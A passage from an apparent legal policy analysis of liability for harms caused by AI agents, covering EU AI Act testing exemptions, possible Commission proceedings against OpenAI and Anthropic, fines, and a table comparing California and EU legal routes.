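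For agents, it would make more sense to base the exemption on whether a test could affect outsiders than to exempt every unreleased model or none. Developers could use a blanket exemption to avoid the Act's duties in the tests where they remove the most safeguards, but without any exemption they would have to meet rules for finished products while still finding out what a model can do. Basing the exemption on outside effects would require reading the present text broadly or amending it.

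The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December, though the decision might slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the most recent account, reports that the Commission is still examining the companies' answers.

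Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. OpenAI may also object to any fine for what it did in July, before the power to impose fines took effect. The Act regulates providers model by model. If agents running on five companies' models cause harm together, each provider may have assessed its own model properly, and none has a clear duty to assess the agents as a group.

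### How the legal routes compare

| Route | What must be foreseen | Who can be held liable | Weak point for groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in California | The kind of harm | Any developer or deployer that failed to take reasonable care | The victim may be unable to prove whose agent caused the harm |
| Unfair competition in California | Nothing, if the company's statements were misleading | The business that made the statements or used the practice | Penalties do not automatically compensate victims |
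| Public nuisance in California | The danger itself; the lead paint ruling required actual knowledge | Anyone who helped to create the danger | An attack on one company may not interfere with a public right |
| EU product liability | No particular harm, but the manufacturer escapes if nobody could have discovered the defect | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and distributors | Companies cannot claim, and many internal tests may not count |
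| California's frontier AI law | Catastrophic risks that are foreseeable and material | Developers of the most advanced models | Many small harms may not count as a single incident |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks that are already occurring or reasonably foreseeable | Providers of general-purpose models | Nobody has a clear duty to assess agents from several providers together |
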